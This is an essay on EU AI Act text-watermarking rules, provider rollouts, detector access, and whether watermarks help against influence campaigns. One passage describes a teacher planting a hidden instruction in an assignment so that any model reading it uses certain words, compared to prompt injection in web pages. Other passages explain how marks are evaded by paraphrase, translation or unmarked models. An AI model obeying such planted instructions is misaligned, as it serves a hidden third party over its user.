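An output watermark can help trace a text only if the company running the model was adding one when the text was generated and somebody with access to the detector runs the test. European law made it much more likely in 2026 that companies would add watermarks, but has so far done little to make it more likely that somebody with access to the detector will check for them.

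### From a withheld detector to a legal duty

OpenAI withheld a working detector for ChatGPT's text in 2024, partly because it feared false positives. It may also have worried about competitive risk, which the Wall Street Journal reported as one of the reasons, according to the newsletter God of Prompt.

Google made the opposite choice, although no law required it. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) announced in May 2024 that the company was extending its image watermark to text and video.

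Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act made marking mandatory on 2 August 2026. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December. It was signed on 8 July, according to Ahmed's *Complete Guide to EU AI Act Watermarking Requirements for Generative AI*. Most of the chatbots people used over the summer qualified for the extra time, according to Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*.

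### What Article 50(2) and the Code require

The provider of an AI system, usually the company behind the product, must ensure that the system's output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking must also be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

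The details are in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary code for companies written by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues and adopted on 10 June 2026. According to Anthropic, around 190 organisations have signed it. Verfassungsblog (2026) expected the European Commission to approve the Code, which would create a presumption that a company following it complies with Article 50(2). However, the Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

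The table sets the four requirements beside the position for text.

| Requirement | What signatories must do | Position for text in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Let people get a detection result and understand it | Only approved groups can use Anthropic's and OpenAI's detectors |
| Reliability | Show low error rates across lengths and subjects | OpenAI misses about one in five unedited 200-token passages |
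| Robustness | Withstand ordinary changes, including synonyms, paraphrase and translation, and test against deliberate attacks | OpenAI's detection rate falls to 17% after synonyms replace a quarter of the words |
| Interoperability | Make detection work across different providers' systems | Signatories have until 2 February 2027 |

The Code sets no numerical limit on errors. Until regulators recognise common benchmarks, companies test against their own and keep records that the authorities can review. The robustness requirement covers paraphrase and translation, so a strict reading would be very hard for any text watermark to meet. The qualifier "to the extent technically feasible" makes compliance possible, but two companies could reasonably disagree about what it requires.

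Signatories may meet the Code's requirements with their marking techniques combined, so in an image, signed metadata can make up for a weak watermark, and vice versa. The Code requires both for most kinds of content, including text inside a PDF, a Word document or a web page. For pasted text, which cannot carry metadata, it accepts a watermark alone.

Very short text is exempt, but free-form text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) must carry a watermark, even though detection is less reliable at that length than in a long document. Companies may also keep a log of what their systems write and search it later, the alternative Aaronson considered at OpenAI, but a log alone is not enough. Bontcheva and colleagues add that this option does not require companies to store users' prompts.

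Some less noticed provisions would matter in a dispute about where a text came from. Anyone who runs a test can ask for a digitally signed result, with a timestamp and a hash that ties it to the exact text submitted. The company may not keep a copy of that text or use it for another purpose, with narrow exceptions such as preventing abuse. If the company replaces its detector, the new one must still find the old marks. If it closes down, it must hand the detector to the authorities. Without these last two rules, a watermark could become unreadable within a few years if the company changed its method or closed.

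The hidden mark is separate from the visible label that Article 50(4) requires on some published text about matters of public interest. A publisher can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, finds it perverse that an article written entirely by AI can appear without a label while an email that Claude only proofread may carry a mark, although the Act exempts that kind of editing. This is less strange than it looks, because an editor can decide whether to take responsibility for an article, but a provider has to mark the text before anyone knows how it will be used. In practice, a light proofread also leaves few marked words to find.

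Rules elsewhere do little to require watermarks in text. California's law applies to AI providers with at least a million users, according to Indicator, a publication that tested companies' detection tools, but it covers only images, video and audio. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, cover text. They require a visible notice and a record in the file's metadata, and they encourage but do not require hidden watermarks.

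### How the rollouts differ

| Provider | Text that carries a mark | Default | Region | Who can test text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 Claude models, in its apps and API and mostly through cloud partners too | On, with no way to turn it off | Worldwide | Eligible organisations and some business customers, in a private preview |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible users; some models in the API | On for ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; off in the API unless the customer enables it | EU for the products, worldwide for the API | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
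| Google | Gemini | On | Began before the EU rule | Unclear; public tools cover images, video and audio |
| Mistral | Method published on 2 December 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Open-weight developers | Depends on who runs the model | Whoever runs the model decides | Varies | Whoever holds the key, if there is one |

Anthropic describes the widest coverage of any of these companies. This includes the API, which other businesses use to build on Claude, and the versions of Claude that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell. Anthropic has also quickly filled the gaps that its help page showed before 10 November for four older models: Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

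For six of the older models, Anthropic warns that the mark may be unreliable when temperature, top_p or top_k has a non-default value. These settings control how readily the model picks less likely tokens, and developers change them for ordinary reasons, such as getting more predictable answers. A company that built a product on Haiku 4.5 a year ago could therefore be publishing text with a weak mark or none without intending to.

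OpenAI chose a narrower rollout on 5 October 2026. Rijo reports that the company would mark ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks, and that it wanted "room to learn from real-world use and feedback" before going further. OpenAI's documents did not explain which users or output would be eligible. Text generated for users outside the EU remains unmarked by default, even if its readers are in the EU. For example, posts that someone in Chicago writes with ChatGPT for a French audience will normally have no watermark.

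The API leaves a wider gap because OpenAI lets each customer decide whether to turn the watermark on. This fits the law, which gives a company that builds its own AI product its own duty to mark the output. But a customer who uses the API to run fake social media accounts has a strong reason to leave the watermark off. Anthropic's worldwide marking closes this gap for its own models. Anthropic explains that it marks text worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region. It is still looking at other approaches, so its coverage could shrink.

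Neither company's test identifies a user. Anthropic's watermark contains no information about the person, organisation or conversation, and OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. This protects users' privacy, but an investigator who finds a watermark in a scam email needs the provider's records to learn which account produced it.

Google's position is the hardest to establish. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a standalone site on 7 October for checking whether content came from Google's AI or its partners' tools. According to Google's *SynthID Detector*, the version Google opened to journalists and other early testers in 2025 accepted text, images, audio and video. But the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, listed only images, audio and video when it described the tools Google has since made public.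 Readers may therefore be unable to check a passage from Gemini.

Mistral published its Keyrings method on the day the EU's transition period ended. It is unclear how widely the company uses the method in its own products.

Developers who only publish a model's weights have the lightest obligations. Article 50(2) applies to whoever offers a finished system, and model developers can sign the Code voluntarily. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage them to build watermarking into their models so that companies building on those models do not have to add it. A European business that offers a chatbot based on a downloaded model must still mark its output. Someone running the same model at home can leave the watermark out, and regulators are unlikely to find out.

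### The argument over restricted detectors

The Code generally requires that if the public may see a system's output, they must be able to test that output, normally free of charge. For text, however, companies may restrict the detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, because text detectors are less reliable and could give misleading results. Companies must still give access to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups. This exception is supposed to be temporary, but it has no fixed end date and lasts until better detection methods become the state of the art.

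OpenAI kept its detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives", Rijo reports. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a school that tested 3,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 30, and a teacher might not know how to interpret one of those results.

Critics reply that a mark is of little use to people who cannot read it. *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) quotes Aaronson, whose work at OpenAI led to the current methods, as "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) makes a similar complaint about Claude, but also explains why AI companies guard their keys. Ball calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency". The Act requires that people get clear information by the time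 they first see the content, and Ball argues that companies are complying only formally, since most of those people have no access to the detectors.

The companies are right about the errors, but restricting access is a poor remedy. It reduces the number of people who can misread a result without making any result more accurate. Schools can apply for access, and they are among the most likely to accuse someone based on a single test. Anyone who is refused access can still turn to a style detector. Bontcheva and colleagues judged detectors that work without a watermark too immature to meet the Act's requirements. Withholding the watermark test therefore leaves the public with tools whose error rates are harder to know.

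Security is a better reason for keeping detailed scores private, but in Meta's experiments a yes-or-no verdict gave attackers little help. Those experiments used Gumbel sampling, so the results might differ for the methods Anthropic and OpenAI use. Still, they suggest that a company could compromise by offering the public a yes-or-no test that accepts only long passages, applies a strict threshold and limits the number of queries. The remaining danger is that people would take "no watermark found" to mean that a person wrote the text.

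Public detectors can also work poorly. Indicator tested the tools of thirteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that they need improvement. It left out Anthropic, which does not generate photorealistic images or video.

### Connecting the detectors in February 2027

Someone who wants to know whether AI wrote a passage rarely knows which company's AI to check for. Signatories therefore have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. The Code lets them adopt a common access method that passes each query to the right detectors, run a joint detector through a consortium, put a publicly readable signpost in the content that identifies the detector to use, or choose another method that works about as well.

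Checking a text with many detectors makes a false positive more likely, just as testing it against many keys does. If ten companies each run an independent test with a false-positive rate of 1%, an unmarked text has a 9.6% chance of being flagged by at least one of them. To bring the overall rate back to 1%, each company would have to lower its own rate to about 0.1%, and would then miss more marked text. A service that combines the detectors will therefore be less reliable for its users than the companies' figures for their own detectors suggest.

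A signpost avoids this problem because only one detector has to run. But in plain text, the signpost would have to be in the wording or in invisible characters. Anyone who can read it may be able to delete it or copy it into other text. The Code requires safeguards against such misuse and leaves their design to the companies.

None of these options would give the public access to the text detectors. A company can meet the February deadline and still limit access to approved experts.

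### Why users objected

Anthropic first disclosed its watermark in an update to its help pages. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg took this as a sign that the company saw the watermark as a compliance matter, not a new feature. Anthropic published a longer explanation on 14 August in response to the strong reaction. Some users cancelled their subscriptions, and the headline of TechRadar's *New models will mark AI-generated content from day one* included a prediction that Claude was "about to start hemorrhaging customers". A common complaint was that the watermark would make Claude's writing worse, but experts rejected this, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

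Mike Masnick thinks the users were right to be angry but chose the wrong target. In his Techdirt article *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), he argues that the AI Act addresses a threat that never really materialised and mainly burdens people who use AI properly. Google had apparently been marking Gemini's text for some time, with far less fuss.

The point about burdens is persuasive whether or not the threat was real. A fraudster can reword the text or switch to an unmarked model, but a job applicant who uses Claude to polish a letter has no reason to think of doing either. How much this hurts the applicant depends on who can run the detector and how they treat the result. Few employers can run it today. Wider access would give more readers useful information but also expose more of these ordinary users.

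### Do providers have a reason to mark?

A watermark mostly benefits people who read the text, but the provider pays for it. Customers who want to pass off generated text as their own will prefer a service without a watermark, so a provider that adds one when its rivals do not may lose those customers and gain nothing in return. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others, even if all of them would accept a rule that applied to everyone.

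OpenAI's behaviour fits this argument well. It withheld its detector while marking was voluntary, and it now marks ChatGPT's text by default only where the law requires it. Google is the main counterexample because it marked text for two years without being required to. It may have had little to lose, since few people noticed and outsiders had little means of checking. If so, voluntary marking and public detection could be harder to achieve together than separately.

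The EU imposes the same duty to mark output on every company that offers a system in its market, which removes most of the advantage of not watermarking. Customers can still switch to an open-weight model, and companies can still leave the mark off outside the EU. The law also gives some customers a reason to ask for a watermark, because a business that builds a product on Claude or GPT has to mark its output too, and a ready-made watermark saves it from developing one. Anthropic already gives detector access to some businesses that need to check their own output to comply with the law.

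Another approach is to find uses for watermarks that benefit the provider directly. A company can use its own watermark to keep its models' text out of future training data, or to catch a rival that trains on its models' answers. Both uses give the company a reason to add a strong watermark, but neither requires a public detector, and a company that wants to catch rivals may prefer to keep its detector secret.

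A third party could also add the mark without the provider's help, and would then hold the key. For example, a teacher could hide an instruction in an assignment that tells any model reading it to use certain words, then look for those words in the essays. But a student can defeat this by retyping the question. The hidden instruction also resembles the ones attackers plant in web pages, which providers are training their models to ignore, so the teacher's method will work less well as that training improves.

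## What a watermark can say about misinformation

A detected watermark is evidence of where a text's wording came from. Misinformation is text that misleads people about the world, and people can produce it with or without a language model. All four combinations occur:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Marked | An accurate press release that Claude translated | An invented news story that Claude wrote for a fake website |
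| Unmarked | A reporter's own account of a council meeting | A rumour that somebody typed by hand |

A detector can tell whether text carries the watermark but not whether its claims are true, because the software adds the mark in the same way whatever the text says. OpenAI similarly warns that its marks on images don't identify who created a picture or why.

A mark could still be indirect evidence of falsehood if people who spread false claims used watermarked models more than everyone else.

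Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 posts about an election are false, 30% of the true posts carry a watermark, and the detector makes no errors. The table shows how the result depends on the habits of the people writing the false posts.

| False posts that carry a mark | Share of marked posts that are false | Share of unmarked posts that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 18% | 6% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 12.5% |

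If 10% of posts are false, and false posts are twice as likely as true ones to carry a mark, 82% of marked posts are still true. If the people who write false posts mostly avoid watermarked models, a mark makes a post less suspicious. Unlike most honest users, deliberate deceivers have a reason to avoid those models, so any link between marks and falsehood would probably weaken once platforms started acting on it.

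### Translated, edited and mixed text

A press release translated by Claude carries Claude's mark, even though the company's staff decided on every claim. Barnes & Thornburg say the mark shows only that Claude "touched" the text at some point, and Anthropic gives the same warning about summaries and converted files.

Propagandists use translation too. OpenAI has described an influence operation, Stop News, whose operators typically pasted a long Russian text into ChatGPT and had it write a video script from the text, then translate the script into French. If ChatGPT had been watermarking its text at the time, a detector could not have distinguished that script from an honest press release that ChatGPT had translated into French.

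Translation can also remove a mark. If Claude writes a false story in English and somebody translates it into Portuguese with an unwatermarked tool, the Portuguese version contains none of Claude's word choices. A fact-checker would therefore want the earliest version of a text, in its original language, before drawing conclusions from a mark or its absence.

Editing a watermarked draft can make the text more accurate and the watermark harder to detect. A reporter who checks the figures and rewrites the weak passages may erase the watermark, but adding one invented quotation barely affects it.

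Asking a model to disguise its writing should not remove the watermark. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes several propagandists who told Claude to remove the usual signs of automated text. That might fool readers and style detectors, but a watermarked model would also watermark the rewritten text. To avoid the watermark, the propagandists would have to rewrite the text themselves or use a model without one.

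Short and mixed texts are also difficult, because they contain less signal relative to noise. OpenAI's detection rate of 80% for 200-token passages gives a rough estimate of the signal per token. If the signal grows in proportion to the number of marked tokens and the noise grows with the square root of the total number of tokens, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would perform about as follows.

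| Text | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|
| A generated social media post of 40 tokens | 18% |
| A generated sentence of 25 tokens, tested alone | 11% |
| The same sentence in a human-written article of 1,000 tokens | Under 2% |

A detector will almost always miss a single false sentence in a long human article, even if a watermarked model wrote that sentence. Testing every sentence separately would help a little, but it would raise a false alarm on about a third of 40-sentence articles. Conversely, if a person inserts one false sentence into a long, accurate, generated article, the detector will probably flag the article because of the true sentences, not the false one.

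### What many posts can reveal together

The best use of a text watermark against misinformation is probably to test many texts at once. One of the operations that Anthropic shut down asked Claude for batches of 50 tweets about Kenyan politics, written to look like the spontaneous opinions of different people. A detector that tested each tweet separately would miss most of them. But if each tweet had 40 tokens, the batch would have 2,000, and on the same assumptions its combined score would be about ten standard deviations above chance. Even if editing removed two thirds of the signal, the detector would flag the batch about 84% of the time.

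A watermark could undermine a campaign's claim that its accounts are independent. In February 2026, OpenAI described an operator who generated batches of short comments that appeared on X and Telegram accounts seemingly based in different parts of the world. If the comments had carried a watermark, a platform could have shown that the same company's model wrote them all.

The watermark could not have shown that the same person was behind the accounts. Claude's watermark doesn't identify the customer, so a hundred unconnected customers produce the same pattern as one customer with a hundred accounts. To tell whether a group of accounts is unusual, an investigator would need to know how common marked text is among ordinary accounts. Suppose Claude's watermark is detectable in posts from a fifth of the accounts in a debate. Among 100 unconnected accounts, about 20 should have marked posts, with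 a standard deviation of 4. If 80 do, chance is not a plausible explanation, but there may be an innocent one. The accounts could belong to immigrants who use Claude to translate their own opinions, or to volunteers whose organisation gave them all the same writing tool.

The investigator must also choose the group before testing it. Searching thousands of accounts for the 50 with the highest scores and then combining them would produce a strong "signal" even in unmarked text. In practice, the platform would usually choose accounts that were created together or repost each other, and use the watermark to support a suspicion it already had.

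Fact-checkers can learn more from a watermark when the falsehood is about who wrote the text. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that had used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles, in about 20 languages, under the names of invented journalists. Articles are long enough to test individually, and a watermark in every one would be good evidence against a site's claim to have its own reporters. A watermark is weaker evidence against personal testimony, because a real witness might use Claude to translate a true account. Another operator used Claude to ghost-write statements for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, and a watermark alone would not distinguish those statements from a translated one.

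Platforms could also label watermarked posts automatically. Brookings considers it realistic to identify most AI-generated content with watermarks that are harder to evade, but expects them to cover mainly popular models and to be of limited use where the stakes are high. Watermarks are therefore better suited to informing readers about everyday content than to detecting government propaganda.

### How companies have found influence campaigns

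There seems to be no public example yet of an influence campaign discovered through a text watermark. Anthropic describes nine campaigns in its September 2026 report and credits other methods for all of them.

| How Anthropic identified the campaign | Campaigns |
|---|---|
| A tip from outside | Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic (from the investigators INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner); fake grassroots posts in Kenya (from OpenAI) |
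| Its own detection systems | An election-manipulation platform in Malaysia; Russian state media |
| Its own investigations | The French advertising agency; Iranian state bodies; fake news in Bangladesh; an exiled Iranian opposition group; an operation directed from the United Arab Emirates |

The evidence against the French agency included near-identical articles that its sites published within three minutes of each other, a pattern anybody could have noticed without a watermark key.

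The absence is partly because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had begun marking text when most of these campaigns took place. But providers will probably continue to rely on other methods, because they can see what their customers ask for. A request for 50 tweets that look spontaneous is stronger evidence of misuse than any watermark in the tweets. Anthropic says it can no longer see a campaign once the material leaves its service. A watermark should be most useful to the platforms and researchers who see only the published posts.

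Many campaigns also depend on text that doesn't come from a watermarked model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who used ChatGPT mainly for posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank with an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI examined 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some with the wrong authors credited. A watermark could have linked the promotional posts to ChatGPT, but the copied articles, which gave the institute its credibility, would have carried none.

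One article called Germany's governing parties the "Svetofor coalition", using a Slavic word for "traffic light" that no English or German speaker would choose. OpenAI took this clumsy phrase as a sign of machine translation from a Slavic language, which suggested more about who wrote the article than a watermark would have.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a network of accounts that falsely claimed their ChatGPT data had been stolen. None of the accounts seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI linked them to a Chinese campaign because they reposted the campaign's material and because accounts from both groups quoted the same tweet within a few hours. OpenAI also notes that China's strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models that the operators run themselves, which leaves the operators to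 decide whether to watermark the output.

Two Six Technologies, which tracks Russian and Chinese influence, also defines inauthentic accounts by how they behave. According to VPN Central's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online*, the EU's diplomatic service examined 540 incidents of foreign manipulation in 2025 and found AI in 27% of them. That figure includes audio and video, so fewer incidents involved generated text, although the investigators may have missed some.

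According to Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, AI has mostly made these campaigns faster and larger, while their quality has stayed low. The larger volume favours watermarking, which works best on large amounts of text. But the campaigns with the widest real audience in Anthropic's report used state media, including an FM radio station. Even if a detector could find the watermark in a transcript of the broadcast, listeners would not see a label.

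### How readers respond to an "AI-generated" label

A label can only help if it changes what people believe or do. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with a total of 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, labeling headlines as AI-generated lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for a "False" label. The AI label had similar effects on true and false headlines, and it reduced trust in human-written headlines too.

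The second experiment helps explain the reaction. Some participants learned that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and AI had improved the style, others that AI had written a first draft, and others that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. The label had a significant effect only when participants heard that AI had done everything or got no explanation. People therefore seem to assume full automation unless told otherwise.

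Automatic labels based on watermarks can seriously mislead readers. A detector can't distinguish a press release Claude invented from one it translated, but readers who see "AI-generated" will tend to assume that the AI did all the work. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* rightly treats grammar correction and full generation as different things to disclose. "Wording may come from an AI model" would be a more accurate label for marked text, though less informative.

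*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* also warns that a post can seem more credible when a model adds material that nobody has verified.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports an experiment in which a representative random sample of 3,861 British adults read an article about universal basic income. Half of them saw a label attributing the article to ChatGPT. The label lowered their rating of the article's accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, but did not change their support for the policy. The effect on perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. It may also be weaker now, since the survey took place in mid-2024, when many people knew little about the technology.

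Persuasion is harder to reduce with labels. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) measured the views of 1,601 Americans before and after they read an AI-generated message about a policy. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Telling people that AI had written the message did not significantly change their support, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it. The confidence interval allows for a reduction in support of at most about 1.7 points. However, the label attributed the message to an "expert AI model", which may have made it sound more authoritative than a plain label would.

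In the experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a plain label based on the EU's design. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, which included hiding its aim of persuading them, the shift fell to 6.3 points. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a machine, so the experiment can't show how a label would affect readers of an anonymous post. But it suggests that people respond more to learning a speaker's aim than to a label, and a watermark contains no information about that aim.

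The wording of a label matters for the same reason. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed misleading AI images to 7,579 Americans in two experiments. In the first, "AI-generated" lowered belief in the claims by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for "False" and 0.27 for "Manipulated". The AI label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share or like the post, while the other labels reduced both. In the second experiment, a label that both disclosed the use of AI and warned that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. A watermark alone can justify the "AI-generated" label, but the more effective warnings require somebody to check the claim.

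### Why unlabelled posts may gain credibility

If a platform labels some posts, readers may assume that the rest are safe. Researchers call this the implied truth effect and first studied it with fact-checkers' warnings. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that the effect persists even after people learn how the warnings work.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect with AI labels on images. They asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States to judge true and false news posts with AI-generated or human-made images. The table shows how labels changed their judgments.

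| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated image | Believed less often | Believed less often |
| Human-made image | No clear change | Believed more often |

Labels helped with only one of the four combinations of claim and image. People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the images were labeled and 82.1% when they weren't. Overall, participants were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones with labels. Their sensitivity, a measure on which zero means guessing, fell from 0.47 to 0.41, a barely significant difference.

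Altay and Gilardi found no such effect on unlabelled headlines, but they can't rule one out. In their second experiment, labelling a headline lowered its rating by 0.11 points on a six-point scale. The estimated gain for unlabelled headlines was 0.04 points, but the confidence interval reached 0.11, so the gain could have been as large as the label's own effect. The evidence for an implied truth effect of AI labels is stronger for images than for text, but the effect may also occur with text.

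The effect would be most harmful if labels depended on watermarks. A propagandist who uses an unmarked model, or rewrites the text until the mark is gone, would get no label and might gain credibility from the labels on other people's posts, while an honest user who leaves the mark in place would be trusted less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments in other settings, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust.

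Explaining why somebody used AI might reduce the penalty. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), Li and Lu found that people responded better to generated news images when the publisher said it used them to protect someone's privacy than when it said it used them to save money. The watermark is the same in both cases, so only the publisher can give that explanation.

### Signing trusted sources instead

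The alternative is to authenticate text from sources that readers already trust. A newspaper or ministry signs each document with a private key, and anybody can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes a single letter, the check fails. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key approved that exact text, whether a person or a model wrote it. C2PA, the standard for signed metadata, can be used both for this and for disclosing the use of AI.

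The main advantage of signing over watermarking is that a newspaper benefits from keeping its signature, and a forger who removes it loses the newspaper's endorsement. A propagandist, by contrast, benefits from removing a watermark. Signing also works without the cooperation of AI companies, so it is just as useful against text from open-weight models and text that people wrote.

The two methods catch different things:

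| Case | Watermark in generated text | Signature from a trusted source |
|---|---|---|
| A watermarked model writes articles for a fake news site | Can show that a model produced the wording | Absent, unless the site signs with its own key |
| A forger changes a figure in a ministry's statement | Finds nothing if a person wrote the statement | Shows that the ministry did not sign this version |
| A fake institute republishes real research under the wrong names | Finds nothing in human-written research | The copy lacks the original publisher's signature |
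| A state broadcaster publishes a false story | Finds a mark only if a watermarked model wrote it | Valid, because the broadcaster did publish it |

The propagandists in the Central African Republic forged communications from the country's defence ministry and gendarmerie. If both bodies had signed everything they published, a journalist could have rejected the forgeries quickly. But readers have to know to expect a signature. Most people who saw a screenshot of a forged document on Telegram would not check for one, and a screenshot of a genuine document would have no signature either.

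A signature also shows only who approved a text. The International Burke Institute could have signed every stolen article with its own key, and the check would have confirmed that the articles came from the institute. Somebody has to decide which keys to trust, and that decision would tend to favour large, established publishers over new ones.

Readers who doubt a quotation from a newspaper can already check the newspaper's website, so signing web articles adds less than it seems to. Signatures help more with files and photographs that people share without a link to the source. They help least with excerpts and translations, because an article's signature matches only the complete original text.

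Neither watermarks nor signatures cover most of what ordinary people write. Suppose one person posts about a chemical plant fire they saw, and another posts about one they made up. Both typed their posts by hand and neither has a signing key that anybody recognises, so there is no watermark to detect and no signature to check. A fact-checker would have to verify the posts another way, such as by calling the fire service.
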